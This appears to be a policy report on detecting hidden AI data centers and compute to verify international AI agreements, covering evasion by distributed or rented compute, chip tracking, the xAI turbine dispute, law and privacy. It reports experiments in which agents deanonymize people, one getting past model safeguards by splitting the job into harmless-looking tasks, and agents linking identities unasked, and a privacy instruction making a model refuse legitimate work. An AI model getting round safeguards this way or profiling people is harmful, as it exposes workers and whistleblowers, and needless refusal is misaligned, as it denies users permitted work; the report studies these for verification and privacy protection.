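Large developers already train across several sites. *Multicluster training*, a page of Glenn Lockwood's online notes, gives Google's Gemini as an example. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines how a company might split a 10 GW training run among distant sites. But if each site still needs a gigawatt, each one is as easy to find as the Abilene site.

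A developer or state hiding computing power would need sites small enough to overlook. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 MW, making it too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even if the split made training 30 percent more expensive, a government determined to break an agreement could easily afford it.

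Nobody knows the penalty at that scale. Epoch AI cites research in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase did the same, training at 20 sites would take about 1.8 times as much compute as training at one, and training at 1,300 sites would take about four times as much. In Parshall's simulation, the penalty is only about 6 percent for roughly 1,300 small sites whose chips have enough memory.

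Several startups already train models over the internet using chips in many places. By the end of 2025, their largest training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Epoch AI doubts that they will catch up this decade, mainly because they would struggle to gather enough chips, a problem that a state wouldn't have if it already owned them.

Epoch AI also expects companies to keep doing most of their training at single sites for now, because the largest sites are growing fast enough. That forecast assumes companies are free to choose the easiest method. If an agreement banned large training runs, anyone who wanted to break it would have a good reason to accept the extra difficulty of training across several sites.

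#### Looking for small sites in electricity data

Electricity data may offer the best chance of finding a distributed network, but utilities hold that data and the public mostly can't see it. Parshall studied clusters of 16 H100s, the smallest in any of the proposed agreements. Including cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households.

About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kW on average, so the amount of electricity a building uses doesn't narrow the search for a hidden AI cluster much. The timing of that use helps more, because most businesses use far less power at night, while a training run uses power around the clock. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a load nearly as steady as an AI cluster's. A utility could therefore often identify a cluster that had its own meter.

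If a cluster shares a meter with a large business, its load is much harder to distinguish, and inspectors would have to visit buildings. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites are large enough to mask 16 chips, and that a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 131 such clusters to finish within two years. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them, inspectors would need to make this many random visits:

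Visits = 235,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/131)) ≈ 5,300

That is about 2,650 visits a year, and Parshall's worst case for the same run is about 6,700. For comparison, the US workplace safety regulator makes about 30,000 inspections a year. An evader who uses smaller clusters has more places to put them but also needs more of them, and inspectors only have to find one.

Smaller training runs are much harder to catch. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 clusters, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. These figures assume that inspectors notice every cluster they visit. If they missed half, they would need about twice as many visits.

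Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before, but the method BC Hydro used in Canada would miss a data center that pays its bills. The utility looked for the gap that stolen electricity leaves between the amount flowing through parts of its network and the amounts on customers' meters. This helped it reduce theft by more than 80 percent. Much of the theft was by cannabis growers, who used 20 to 40 kW each by Parshall's estimate.

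#### Closing the gap in the rules

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) originally required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI later found that an evader could train a model across many unregistered clusters. Its solution, described in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), is to limit memory as well. Every site in a DiLoCo network has to hold a full copy of the model, so a limit on memory also limits the model's size.

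MIRI estimates that this change would nearly double an evader's costs and require five times as many sites. A frontier-scale network would then need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. Many people would therefore know about the network, as Epoch AI says of a gigawatt site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that whistleblower programs could work even against small clusters.

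### Rented capacity and converted buildings

A developer or state can also add compute without constructing a new building. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. In December 2025, the Chinese company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips through a Japanese cloud provider. That is about 38,000 H100e, nearly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. These arrangements were neither secret nor illegal under US law at the time.

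Renting can hide who benefits from a data center. An agent could find the building in permits and images and still credit all its compute to the wrong country. The customer's name is more likely to appear in news reports, or in the cloud provider's accounts if one customer brings in much of its revenue. The Carnegie Endowment expects Chinese customers to use much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years, so estimates of national compute based only on location could stay wrong for years.

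Converting an existing building into a data center avoids the land clearing and steel frames that satellites usually detect. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a disguised industrial building a more likely way to hide a data center than an underwater site, which would be most visible during construction and maintenance. xAI reportedly set up its first Colossus cluster in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days, so an annual check of satellite images could miss an entire conversion.

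The chips still need power and cooling, however. An agent can compare earlier and later images of an old building to spot new cooling units, and it can look for permits for generators or a larger grid connection. At Colossus, gas turbines outside the building attracted attention.

There are also fewer places to hide a larger cluster. Parshall estimates that only about fifty industrial sites in the United States use enough electricity to mask 20,000 H100s. All of them are in closely documented industries, such as oil refining, steel and chipmaking.

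Refitting an ordinary data center leaves fewer traces than building a new one because the generators, cooling and large power supply are already there. Scher and Thiergart noted in 2024 that more than 80 percent of data center power went to uses other than AI, so there were many candidates for refitting. A modern AI rack can draw around ten times as much power as an ordinary one, so a refit often requires new cooling equipment, which may appear in building permits or images. If the existing equipment is enough, records of chip purchases are probably the best evidence.

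### Overstated and understated plans

A developer may have reasons to make a known site look larger or smaller than it is. Exaggerated building plans are fairly easy to expose, because the buildings won't appear in later images. It is much harder to tell whether the developer meant to mislead. Crusoe, for example, cut its plans for the Goodnight site in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, according to Epoch AI. Building permits and images would look the same whether or not the original plan was sincere.

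Exaggerating the number of chips inside a finished building is harder to expose, since a building with half-empty racks looks the same from above as one with full racks. Electricity use would be the best check, if the utility or the operator disclosed it. A listed company's accounts may also show that it hasn't spent enough to buy the chips it claims to have.

A developer can understate a project by describing only its first phase or applying for one building at a time. Documents written for other purposes, such as land purchases, tax agreements and requests for grid power, often show the larger plan. At Helios, for example, the approved grid power was more than four times the likely output of the generators in the air permit. A state can hide more than a company because it can order its agencies and utilities to withhold such documents. Outsiders would then have to rely mostly on images.

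### Tracking chips from the factory

All these ways of avoiding detection require chips, and Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories needed to make AI chips. That is one reason they would rather track chips than search for hidden sites. Another is that inspectors would end up counting the chips inside data centers anyway. Tracking would also avoid many inspections of data centers that don't do AI work, some of which run classified government systems.

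Tracking also works better than site searches when clusters are small. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that verifiers can follow each chip, however many are in the same building. If they tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start of an agreement, to find the chips already in use. A state couldn't evade tracking by making frontier chips in a secret factory, because such factories are currently too large and complex to build covertly. But stealing chips in transit would become more attractive if a violation required only a few.

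Public records can't supply most of what a chip-tracking system needs. Verifiers would need production figures from chip factories and packaging plants, a register of every sale and resale, and proof that the chips are still where their owners say they are. Epoch AI's ownership estimates are much too crude for this because they don't follow individual chips.

Inspectors could prove where the chips are by visiting data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart also describe locating chips by timing their replies to signals from servers around the world. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km from the server. This shows which region a chip is in, but not which building. The method also relies on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could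 fake the chip's location. Inspections could begin as soon as governments agreed to them, but location checks would probably require more secure chips.

The hardest chips to account for are those sold before tracking begins. Suppose a million H100e were missing out of a world total of 20 million, or 5 percent. If the total grew 2.6 times a year and verifiers tracked every new chip, the missing million would be less than 1 percent of the total after two years.

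The missing chips could still become more dangerous over that time because training methods improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years the same chips could train models that would have required nine million H100e at the start.

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centers as well as chips, and agents could help by searching public records. If a government declared 50,000 H100e at a site, an agent could compare that number with the site's cooling equipment and power supply. If the site had enough cooling for 200,000 H100e, inspectors should visit it early.

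## What governments and civil society can do with a finding

The best-documented case of outsiders acting on evidence about an AI data center concerns gas turbines rather than chips. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, installed dozens of turbines in and around Memphis to power its Colossus data centers. Residents, lawyers and journalists used photographs, thermal images and public records to show how many there were. The dispute has lasted more than two years, and accounts of what xAI's permits allowed still differ.

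### The first site, in Memphis

xAI began installing turbines soon after the local chamber of commerce announced the project on June 5, 2024. Residents noticed them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, a timeline by the nonprofit law firm that represents several local groups. The firm asked the Shelby County Health Department for the permits. On August 1, a county attorney replied that there were "no construction or operating applications" for the address.

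In *xAI's Turbines Likely Require Air Permits*, a letter to the department, Pearson, Adams and colleagues (2024) quoted that reply and counted at least 18 turbines with a combined capacity of about 100 MW. The Federation of American Scientists instead reports that xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024. The county's reply is better evidence because the county issues the permits. xAI first applied for a permit, covering 15 turbines, in January 2025.

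The letter separated known facts from suspicions. Four of the turbines were a model identifiable from the property line, so their fuel use could be looked up. Each burned about 155 million British thermal units an hour, far above the 10 million at which federal standards for stationary turbines apply. The only information on the other 14 was an unverified report based on satellite images, so the letter said that these "appear" to need permits.

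The county held that temporary turbines could run for 364 days without a permit. The groups replied that this exemption is for "nonroad engines", and that an engine covered by the federal standards can't be one.

On March 31, 2025, a plane flying for the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines at xAI's data center in Memphis. The city's mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images from a second flight showed more than 30 running. On June 17, the law center notified xAI that the NAACP, a civil rights organization, intended to sue. A satellite image from July 1 still showed at least 24 turbines, according to the law center's *Memphis health leaders grant air permit for xAI data center* (2025). On July 2, the county approved a permit for 15 turbines, and xAI removed the temporary ones.

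The groups appealed, but in December the county's air pollution board voted six to one to dismiss the appeal. The Tri-State Defender reports that the removal of the temporary turbines counted in xAI's favor. The county's lawyer told the board that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had advised the department that such turbines needed no permit.

### The second site, in Southaven

On the day the groups filed that appeal, an xAI subsidiary bought a former power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power the Colossus 2 data center. This time xAI consulted the regulator first. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental agency told the company in July 2025 that the gas turbines would be exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months.

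The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) draws on emails between xAI's consultants and the agency. The first three turbines arrived on August 1, 2025, and the consultants expected 27 on site by December 18, with a combined capacity of 495 MW. Aerial photographs are consistent with the emails, showing 18 turbines on October 31 and at least 27 by January 3.

A thermal image from October 31 showed at least nine of the 18 turbines running. Five days later, the consultants said all the turbines of the two main types were operating, so the count from a single flight may have been too low.

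The photographs also helped the NAACP check claims about pollution controls. The consultants had said that the last nine turbines would not run until their controls were in place. On one of the two turbine types, the controls include a large exhaust duct and a stack about three stories high, both visible in photographs. These controls were still incomplete on January 8. The NAACP also argues that the concrete pads under the turbines show that xAI meant the plant to last. The pads are some evidence of that, but a company might also pour concrete for a plant it needs for only a year.

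In January 2026, the EPA stated in a revised rule that even portable turbines need permits. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes thermal drone footage of the unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks later. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines on March 10. The NAACP sued on April 14, still treating the 27 turbines as unpermitted and citing a state rule that a later permit does not excuse earlier violations.

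xAI kept adding turbines after the lawsuit began. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, took the figure of 59 from regulators' emails. On July 31, the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had agreed with the state to remove all 69 temporary turbines, according to Nguyen (2026), in *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*. A month later it said it had shut down 11.

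| Date | Site | Permit in force | Turbines | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Memphis | None | At least 18 | Ground photographs, satellite images |
| March 31, 2025 | Memphis | None | 35 | Aerial photographs |
| July 1, 2025 | Memphis | None (15 the next day) | At least 24 | Satellite image |
| October 19, 2025 | Memphis | 15 | 12 | Satellite image |
| October 31, 2025 | Southaven | None | 18 | Aerial photographs, consultants' emails |
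| April 7, 2026 | Southaven | 41 | At least 27, which the NAACP calls unpermitted | Satellite image |
| July 31, 2026 | Southaven | 41 | 69 temporary | Agreement with the state |

The US Justice Department tried to end the NAACP's case, but on October 19 the court ruled that the government can't unilaterally dismiss a citizens' lawsuit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On October 30, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" and that the state agency's opinion did not bind the court. Her ruling lets the case continue but imposes no penalty.

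Residents have filed a separate suit over the plant's noise. The company is still expanding. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Elon Musk announced the two data centers in late October.

### What made the evidence effective

The groups had a count from satellite images by August 2024, but the county took no enforcement action. The 2025 photographs had more effect, partly because the law center published them about two weeks before a public hearing on xAI's permit, which hundreds of people attended. The thermal images then contradicted what the mayor had said.

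The accusation was also simple. The law requires permits for turbines above a certain size, so the groups could count turbines and look for a permit without knowing anything about the facility's chips.

It is less clear that the evidence made xAI remove the Memphis turbines. By May 2025, the city's utility was supplying 150 MW to the site and building a substation for another 150 MW, so the company needed them less. Its experience in Memphis also did not stop xAI from later installing almost twice as many temporary turbines in Southaven.

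The possible fines are small compared with xAI's investment in Memphis, which ProPublica puts at $12 billion. The maximum is $124,426 a day for each violation, or about $45 million a year. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would rise to about $1.2 billion a year. An order to switch off the turbines could cost xAI much more, because it would cut the data center's power supply.

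The consultants' emails are more useful than the photographs for estimating compute, because they give the turbines' capacity. Using the conversion factors Epoch AI used for the Stargate site in Abilene, 495 MW could run chips equivalent to about 430,000 H100s. This is only a rough guide to what Colossus 2 contained at the time, because some turbines may have been spares and the site may have had other power sources.

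### From a lead to a remedy

The Memphis groups went through most of the steps that any verifier would need to take, from a first lead to a remedy. How much evidence each step needs depends on the cost of being wrong, just as it does when an agent decides whether to name a site's owner. If acting on a true finding does an amount of good B, and acting on a false one does an amount of harm C, it makes sense to act when the probability that the finding is true exceeds:

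C ÷ (B + C)

If a mistaken question to the operator does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good, a finding with a 10 percent chance of being right is enough to justify asking. A public accusation does far more harm when mistaken, so it needs much stronger evidence.

| Step | Evidence needed | Cost if the finding is false |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a second source | Any plausible lead | A few hours, or the price of an image |
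| Ask the operator | Two sources that agree, or one very clear one | Some annoyance |
| Refer it to a regulator | Specific facts and the rule they may break | Wasted official time |
| Inspect | A discrepancy that the operator hasn't explained | Disruption and a risk to trade secrets |
| Publish an accusation | Near certainty about the facts, with the evidence saved | Harm to the company and to the verifier's credibility, possibly a lawsuit |
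| Impose a remedy | Proof that meets the legal standard, after a hearing | An unjust fine or shutdown |

An inspection needs less evidence than a public accusation because it is meant to find out the truth, and inspectors can keep the results confidential. A verifier who suspects something but can't prove it should therefore go to a regulator before the press, unless the regulator has already refused to act. An AI agent can do much of the work for the first two rows of the table, but a person should make the decisions in the rows below.

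The second source should have a different origin from the first. At Southaven, the aerial photographs and the consultants' emails both indicated 18 turbines, which is strong evidence because they came from people on opposite sides of the dispute.

Asking the operator about a finding can change what it means. Anyone who asked xAI about its Southaven turbines in the autumn of 2025 could have learned of the state's letter saying that the company needed no permit. An accusation that xAI was knowingly breaking the law would then have been much weaker. Judge Brown accepted that the agency had "fairly notified" the company of its position. A verifier should therefore report the number of turbines and the missing permit as facts, and present the claim of illegality as a legal argument until a court decides it.

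Asking also gives a dishonest operator time to hide evidence, for example by towing away turbines on trailers. The verifier should therefore save dated images before making contact.

False accusations between governments can do far more harm. In February 2003, the United States showed the UN Security Council satellite images as evidence that Iraq was hiding chemical weapons, and invaded the following month. American investigators later found no stockpiles. The buildings and trucks in the images were real, but the analysts had misjudged their purpose. An accusation about how a data center is used would carry the same risk.

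### Mapping, residents' reports and lawsuits

Residents are often the first to notice a problem. In Southaven, neighbors began complaining about noise in November 2025, which the law center calls the first public sign that the turbines were operating. But people who hear turbines usually can't tell how many there are, how much power they produce or whether they have permits.

Public records requests can reveal plans even earlier. In May 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) obtained a document that xAI's consultants had prepared for the second Memphis site before the company applied for an air permit there. An agent that watched only the permit database would have found no sign of these plans. E&E News' *Enviros appeal permit for Musk’s xAI turbines* reports that documents showed the company considering 40 to 90 turbines for that site.

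Mapping projects such as Epoch AI's database cover many more places and use the same methods at each, so readers can compare sites. But no one has to respond to a map, and its makers may not know which local rules apply.

A lawsuit can force a company to respond, but it is slow and expensive, and the people suing must show that the violation harms them. The NAACP's complaint describes a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the Southaven turbines and wears earplugs at night. For most violations, the Clean Air Act requires 60 days' notice before suing, and citizens can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court. More than two years passed between the groups' first letter to the county and Judge Brown's ruling on the turbines.

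These methods work best together. Each month, an agent could compare the equipment at every mapped site with the site's permits and send any mismatch to a local group, which could check it on the ground and find a lawyer if necessary.

None of this would help someone who objects only to the amount of compute at a site. The groups around Memphis could sue because the turbines polluted the air. Without a law that limits compute or requires its disclosure, a correct estimate of a site's chips would not give anyone grounds to sue.

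### What current law allows

Governments can already act on many findings from a search for compute. Environmental agencies can order a company to stop running equipment that lacks a permit. Under Shelby County's air code, the health officer "shall" issue a notice when evidence establishes a violation. Securities regulators can investigate a listed company that misleads investors about a site, and customs and export officials can follow up on evidence of smuggled chips.

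The EU AI Act is the most relevant law for AI developers, but it regulates models rather than data centers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and demand documents from the companies that provide them. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include supplying false information.

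The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Knowing a data center's size does little to help enforce this rule. If the chips run at 40 percent of their peak speed, one Abilene building with 127,000 H100e could perform 10²⁵ operations in about 28 hours. A site with 10,000 H100e, near the limit of what satellites can reliably detect, would need about 15 days. Almost any site large enough to detect could therefore train such a model, and outsiders can't see whether it has.

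The Commission could still use a public finding as grounds for questioning a company. If the company reported training a model on far fewer chips than its buildings seem to hold, officials could ask what the other chips were used for. The Act also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate such a model even if the company hasn't reported it. But while the Act lets the Commission evaluate models through software interfaces and source code, it doesn't mention entering a data center.

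Public records could help enforce the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, which requires data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to submit reports. Nearly 1,400 of the eligible data centers had not reported. An agent could use permits and images to list large European sites. National officials, who can see the confidential reports, could then check which of those sites had not reported.

No government appears to have announced that it monitors AI compute through public records, though intelligence agencies may do so in secret. Official efforts mostly depend on operators' reports, as with the EU directive and the American pilot surveys. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report the location and total computing power of large clusters. Public records would have helped to check those reports, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

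### How nuclear inspectors use open information

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has much more experience turning public information into inspections. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* that it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Its analysts compare what each state declares with inspection results, satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and news reports.

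Iran is the best-known example. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group publicly described two secret nuclear sites, at Natanz and Arak. The head of the IAEA asked Iranian officials about them in September, and in December an American research institute published commercial satellite images of both. Inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003. In September 2005, the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement.

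The news reports and images gave the agency a reason to ask for access, and the inspections and Iran's own records then supplied most of the proof. Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation, because the rules Iran then followed required it to declare a new facility only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. An AI agreement would have the same problem if it didn't require states to declare data centers while still under construction.

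The agency can get access faster in countries that have adopted its Additional Protocol, a set of stronger rules from 1997. If a state's declaration conflicts with other information, inspectors can ask to visit, usually with 24 hours' notice. They normally have to let the state explain the discrepancy first.

AI verifiers would need to work faster than the IAEA did in Iran, where its board took three years to reach its finding. If the world's compute kept growing by a factor of 2.6 each year, it would increase by about 60 percent in six months and about eighteenfold in three years.

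### Where open sources fit in proposed agreements

The main proposals for AI agreements use open sources to decide where inspectors should look. Wasil and colleagues list satellite images, energy monitoring and customs data among the methods that need little or no access. Their other methods depend on inspections or special rules for the hardware.

Baker and colleagues put less weight on open sources. They proposed six largely independent layers of verification, based on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices, staff interviews, and whistleblowers. These layers all work mainly at sites that inspectors already know about or can learn about from insiders, so public records would mostly help find other sites. Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, which puts chip tracking first, public records would mainly help check the sites that governments declare.

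Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude in their 2026 proposal that a global AI treaty needs its own inspectorate and shouldn't add the work to the IAEA's duties. The proposal came out of a two-day research event at Uppsala University in Sweden. They studied 99 verification arrangements in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Countries in two-party treaties inspected each other 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many countries used international inspectors 47 percent of the time. Because that second figure is less than half, the data support their conclusion only moderately.

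The researchers propose an inspectorate that would monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with readings that companies volunteer. Unusual readings would trigger inspections automatically. They argue that countries have avoided demanding an inspection when the suspect had a powerful ally, so an agreement shouldn't depend on someone being willing to make an accusation.

Automatic triggers would remove that political obstacle, but they could also produce more false alarms than inspectors could handle. If the network checked 500 data centers every week and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them each time, it would trigger 260 unnecessary inspections a year. The international body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has only about 100 inspectors. If agents first compared each alarm with permits, recent images and the operator's explanation, and ruled out nine in ten of the false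 ones, 26 unnecessary inspections a year would remain.

The researchers also worry that inspectors would earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 or more. This pay gap is a bigger problem for judging whether a model is dangerous than for checking the size of a data center, because checking size mostly requires people who understand power and cooling.

An agreement could also protect the open sources. Ten of the arrangements in the Uppsala study forbid countries to interfere with each other's satellites and similar monitoring, and seven ban deliberate concealment. All 17 come from two-party treaties. An AI agreement could apply both rules to many countries and could, for example, ban covers over cooling equipment. It could also require governments to keep data center permits public and let commercial satellites photograph the sites, within limits that protect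 military bases and private homes.

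## Limiting harm to privacy and security

The records that help verify a data center also contain information about people. An air permit usually names the employee who signed the application, and a deed names the family that sold the land. Job advertisements and social media profiles can show who maintains the cooling plant or guards the gate. Detailed electricity data can show when someone is at home. An agent looking for a building collects much of this along the way, and its user could easily ask it about the people instead.

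### How harmless records add up

Most of these records do little harm on their own, but together they can expose someone. Suppose an anonymous post complains about safety at a site with 3,000 workers, about as many as Stargate Abilene had in July 2025. The post mentions the writer's trade, home state and previous employer. If each detail fits one worker in ten and the details are independent, only about three workers fit all of them. A fourth such detail would probably leave just the writer. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) cites a well-known estimate that zip code, birth date and gender can single out 87 percent of Americans.

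People have known about this problem for decades. The amount of work it took to combine the records protected most people, but agents do that work cheaply. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the names and employers of 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person, 93 percent of them correct, in 21 minutes and for less than $3. Human experts found 15 facts per person in 18 minutes, all of them correct.

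The agent was no faster than the experts, but a user can run thousands of copies at once. At less than $3 each, profiles of all 3,000 workers at Abilene would cost under $9,000. One person working at the experts' pace would need about 900 hours. The agent would probably find less about a typical electrician than about a typical academic, since academics publish papers and often have personal websites.

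### Experiments on identifying people

Several experiments in 2026 tested whether agents could put names to anonymous text. Two of them used interviews with professionals about how they used AI at work, which Anthropic had published with the names removed in December 2025. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used ordinary AI models with web search to link six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works. Splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks was enough to get around the models' safeguards. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified nine of 33 scientists correctly, as far as the researchers could judge, and got two wrong.

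Nobody outside Anthropic can fully check those matches, so Lermen and colleagues also ran a test with known answers. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, summarized their posts and removed names, usernames and links. The agent then searched the web for each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. It named 226 correctly (67 percent) and 25 incorrectly. People who link to their own profiles are easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous, so the success rate would be lower for a careful whistleblower.

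In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) invented 822 interviews based on real people who had described themselves on Reddit, so that the correct answers would be known. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, most of which could make up to ten web searches per interview. The best five identified 47 to 48 percent of the people. Three open-weight models identified 15 to 28 percent without web search, using only what they had learned in training. For the six strongest combinations, 89 to 97 percent of the names given with high confidence were correct, so an attacker would know which answers to trust.

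Removing names from the text gave only modest protection, because a description of someone's role, project and dates can be as revealing as a name. Wen and Li used standard software to mask names and similar details in 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. After masking, at least one model still identified the person in 85 percent of them.

Agents can also identify people without being asked, which is the more likely problem in a search for data centers. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents pairs of ten-record tables, one with names or customer numbers and one without. Exactly one person appeared in both tables. They then asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person's two records in 46 of 60 cases, and GPT-5 did so in eight.

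An instruction to protect privacy cut Claude's rate to about 7 percent and GPT-5's to zero, and the models completed the task only slightly less often. But when the user asked for a specific person's record, the same instruction lowered Claude's completion score from 0.99 to 0.45 because Claude also refused legitimate work. Matching two records of one construction project requires similar reasoning, so a broad privacy instruction could make an agent refuse to connect a shell company to its parent.

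None of these experiments used permits or land records, so their percentages can't be applied directly to them. But the experiments show that a verifier can't rely on removing names or instructing the agent to avoid harm.

### What the law settles

In the United States, the main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches by the government but not by private groups such as Epoch AI. For a government agency, the closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986). After Dow refused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, the agency hired a commercial photographer to photograph the plant from the air without a warrant, from as low as 1,200 feet.

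The Court ruled 5 to 4 that this was not a search. It compared the open areas of the plant to an open field and noted that anyone with a plane and an aerial camera could have taken the same pictures. The outdoor chillers and generators at a data center can be photographed from the air in much the same way.

The ruling left two relevant questions open. The Court said that using "satellite technology" not generally available to the public might require a warrant. Anyone can now buy commercial satellite images, so that warning probably applies only to more advanced government satellites. The Court also said that Dow had a reasonable expectation of privacy inside its covered buildings. A thermal image of outdoor cooling units seems similar to the Dow photographs, but one that showed the heat of server rows through a roof would be harder to defend. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court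 ruled that pointing a thermal camera at a home is a search.

*Dow* doesn't give competitors the same freedom as regulators. The Court noted that trade secret law could stop a competitor from photographing a plant to copy what it saw.

The second important case is *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which police had obtained a suspect's past phone locations. The Court held 5 to 4 that this was a search and usually needs a warrant, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data* (2018). Its reasoning resembles the argument about combining records, since one location reveals little but a long series shows visits to doctors, political offices and other people's homes.

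On June 29, 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery had made Google hand over the locations of all phones within 150 meters of the bank over one hour, then more data on some of them. The Court held that obtaining even this limited amount of data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. A government agency that used phone location data to count a data center's workers would now clearly be conducting a search.

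Neither case settles whether a government can combine deeds, permits and social media posts into a profile. In both cases the police demanded private data from a company, whereas these records are open to everyone. A court could extend *Carpenter* to such profiles, but the ruling is narrow. According to its official summary on FindLaw, it doesn't address other business records that might incidentally reveal someone's location, or collection for foreign affairs and national security. The exception for foreign affairs and national security could cover much of the work of verifying an international agreement.

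In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit ruled on the collection of household electricity data. The public utility in Naperville, Illinois, recorded each home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Appliances use power in distinctive patterns, so the readings could show when people slept, ate or went out. The court held that collecting the data was a search. It found the search reasonable because the utility needed the data to run a modern grid, had no interest in prosecuting anyone, and had promised not to give customer data to the police without a warrant or court order.

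The court warned that it might rule differently if the utility took readings more often or if the police had easier access to the data. A government that searched meter data for illegal AI clusters would be looking for violations, so one of the court's main reasons for allowing the collection would not apply. The ruling covers homes and is binding only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. It offers little guidance on warehouses or factories, where owners can expect less privacy.

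#### European data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private groups and most public bodies. It covers information about any identifiable living person, even if that information is already public. It therefore covers the name of an engineer who signed a permit, but not a company's power figures.

Under the GDPR, a private verifier searching for data centers can rely on a "legitimate interest" if it outweighs the interests of the people whose data it handles. The verifier must collect no more personal data than it needs, and must usually inform those people unless that would take disproportionate effort. Member states must provide exemptions for journalism where they are needed to protect free expression. It is less clear whether a research group that publishes a map would qualify for those exemptions, or how a regulator would judge an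 agent that reads every permit in a country to find a few dozen sites.

European law also makes it harder to find out who is behind a company. In November 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the public, because it interfered too much with the owners' privacy. Newer rules give access to journalists and campaign groups that work against money laundering, but a group that only wants to count AI chips might not qualify.

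### Using the same tools on other people

An agent that can trace a shell company can also trace the people who oppose its data center. Comment letters and sign-in sheets from permit hearings often contain names and home addresses. Lawsuits contain more personal details, because people who sue over pollution have to explain how it affects them. The NAACP's complaint about the Southaven turbines, for example, describes where a nurse lives and how she sleeps. For a few dollars per person, a company or an angry supporter of the data center could have an agent profile everyone who spoke at a hearing.

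Many American agencies keep public logs of records requests, which can show what a journalist investigating data centers is working on. An agent could compare those requests with published stories and staff lists to guess which official was the journalist's source.

Searches for small AI clusters put ordinary businesses most at risk, because these clusters are hard to tell apart from hospitals and warehouses. A wide search would put many innocent companies on a list of suspects. An agency that kept the list could later use it to look for other things, such as tax evasion or unlicensed work.

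In November 2025, a California court ruled that Sacramento's public utility had broken state law by searching the electricity records of whole zip codes to help police find cannabis growers. A search for hidden chips would need nearly the same software, because growers and small AI clusters both use unusually large and steady amounts of power.

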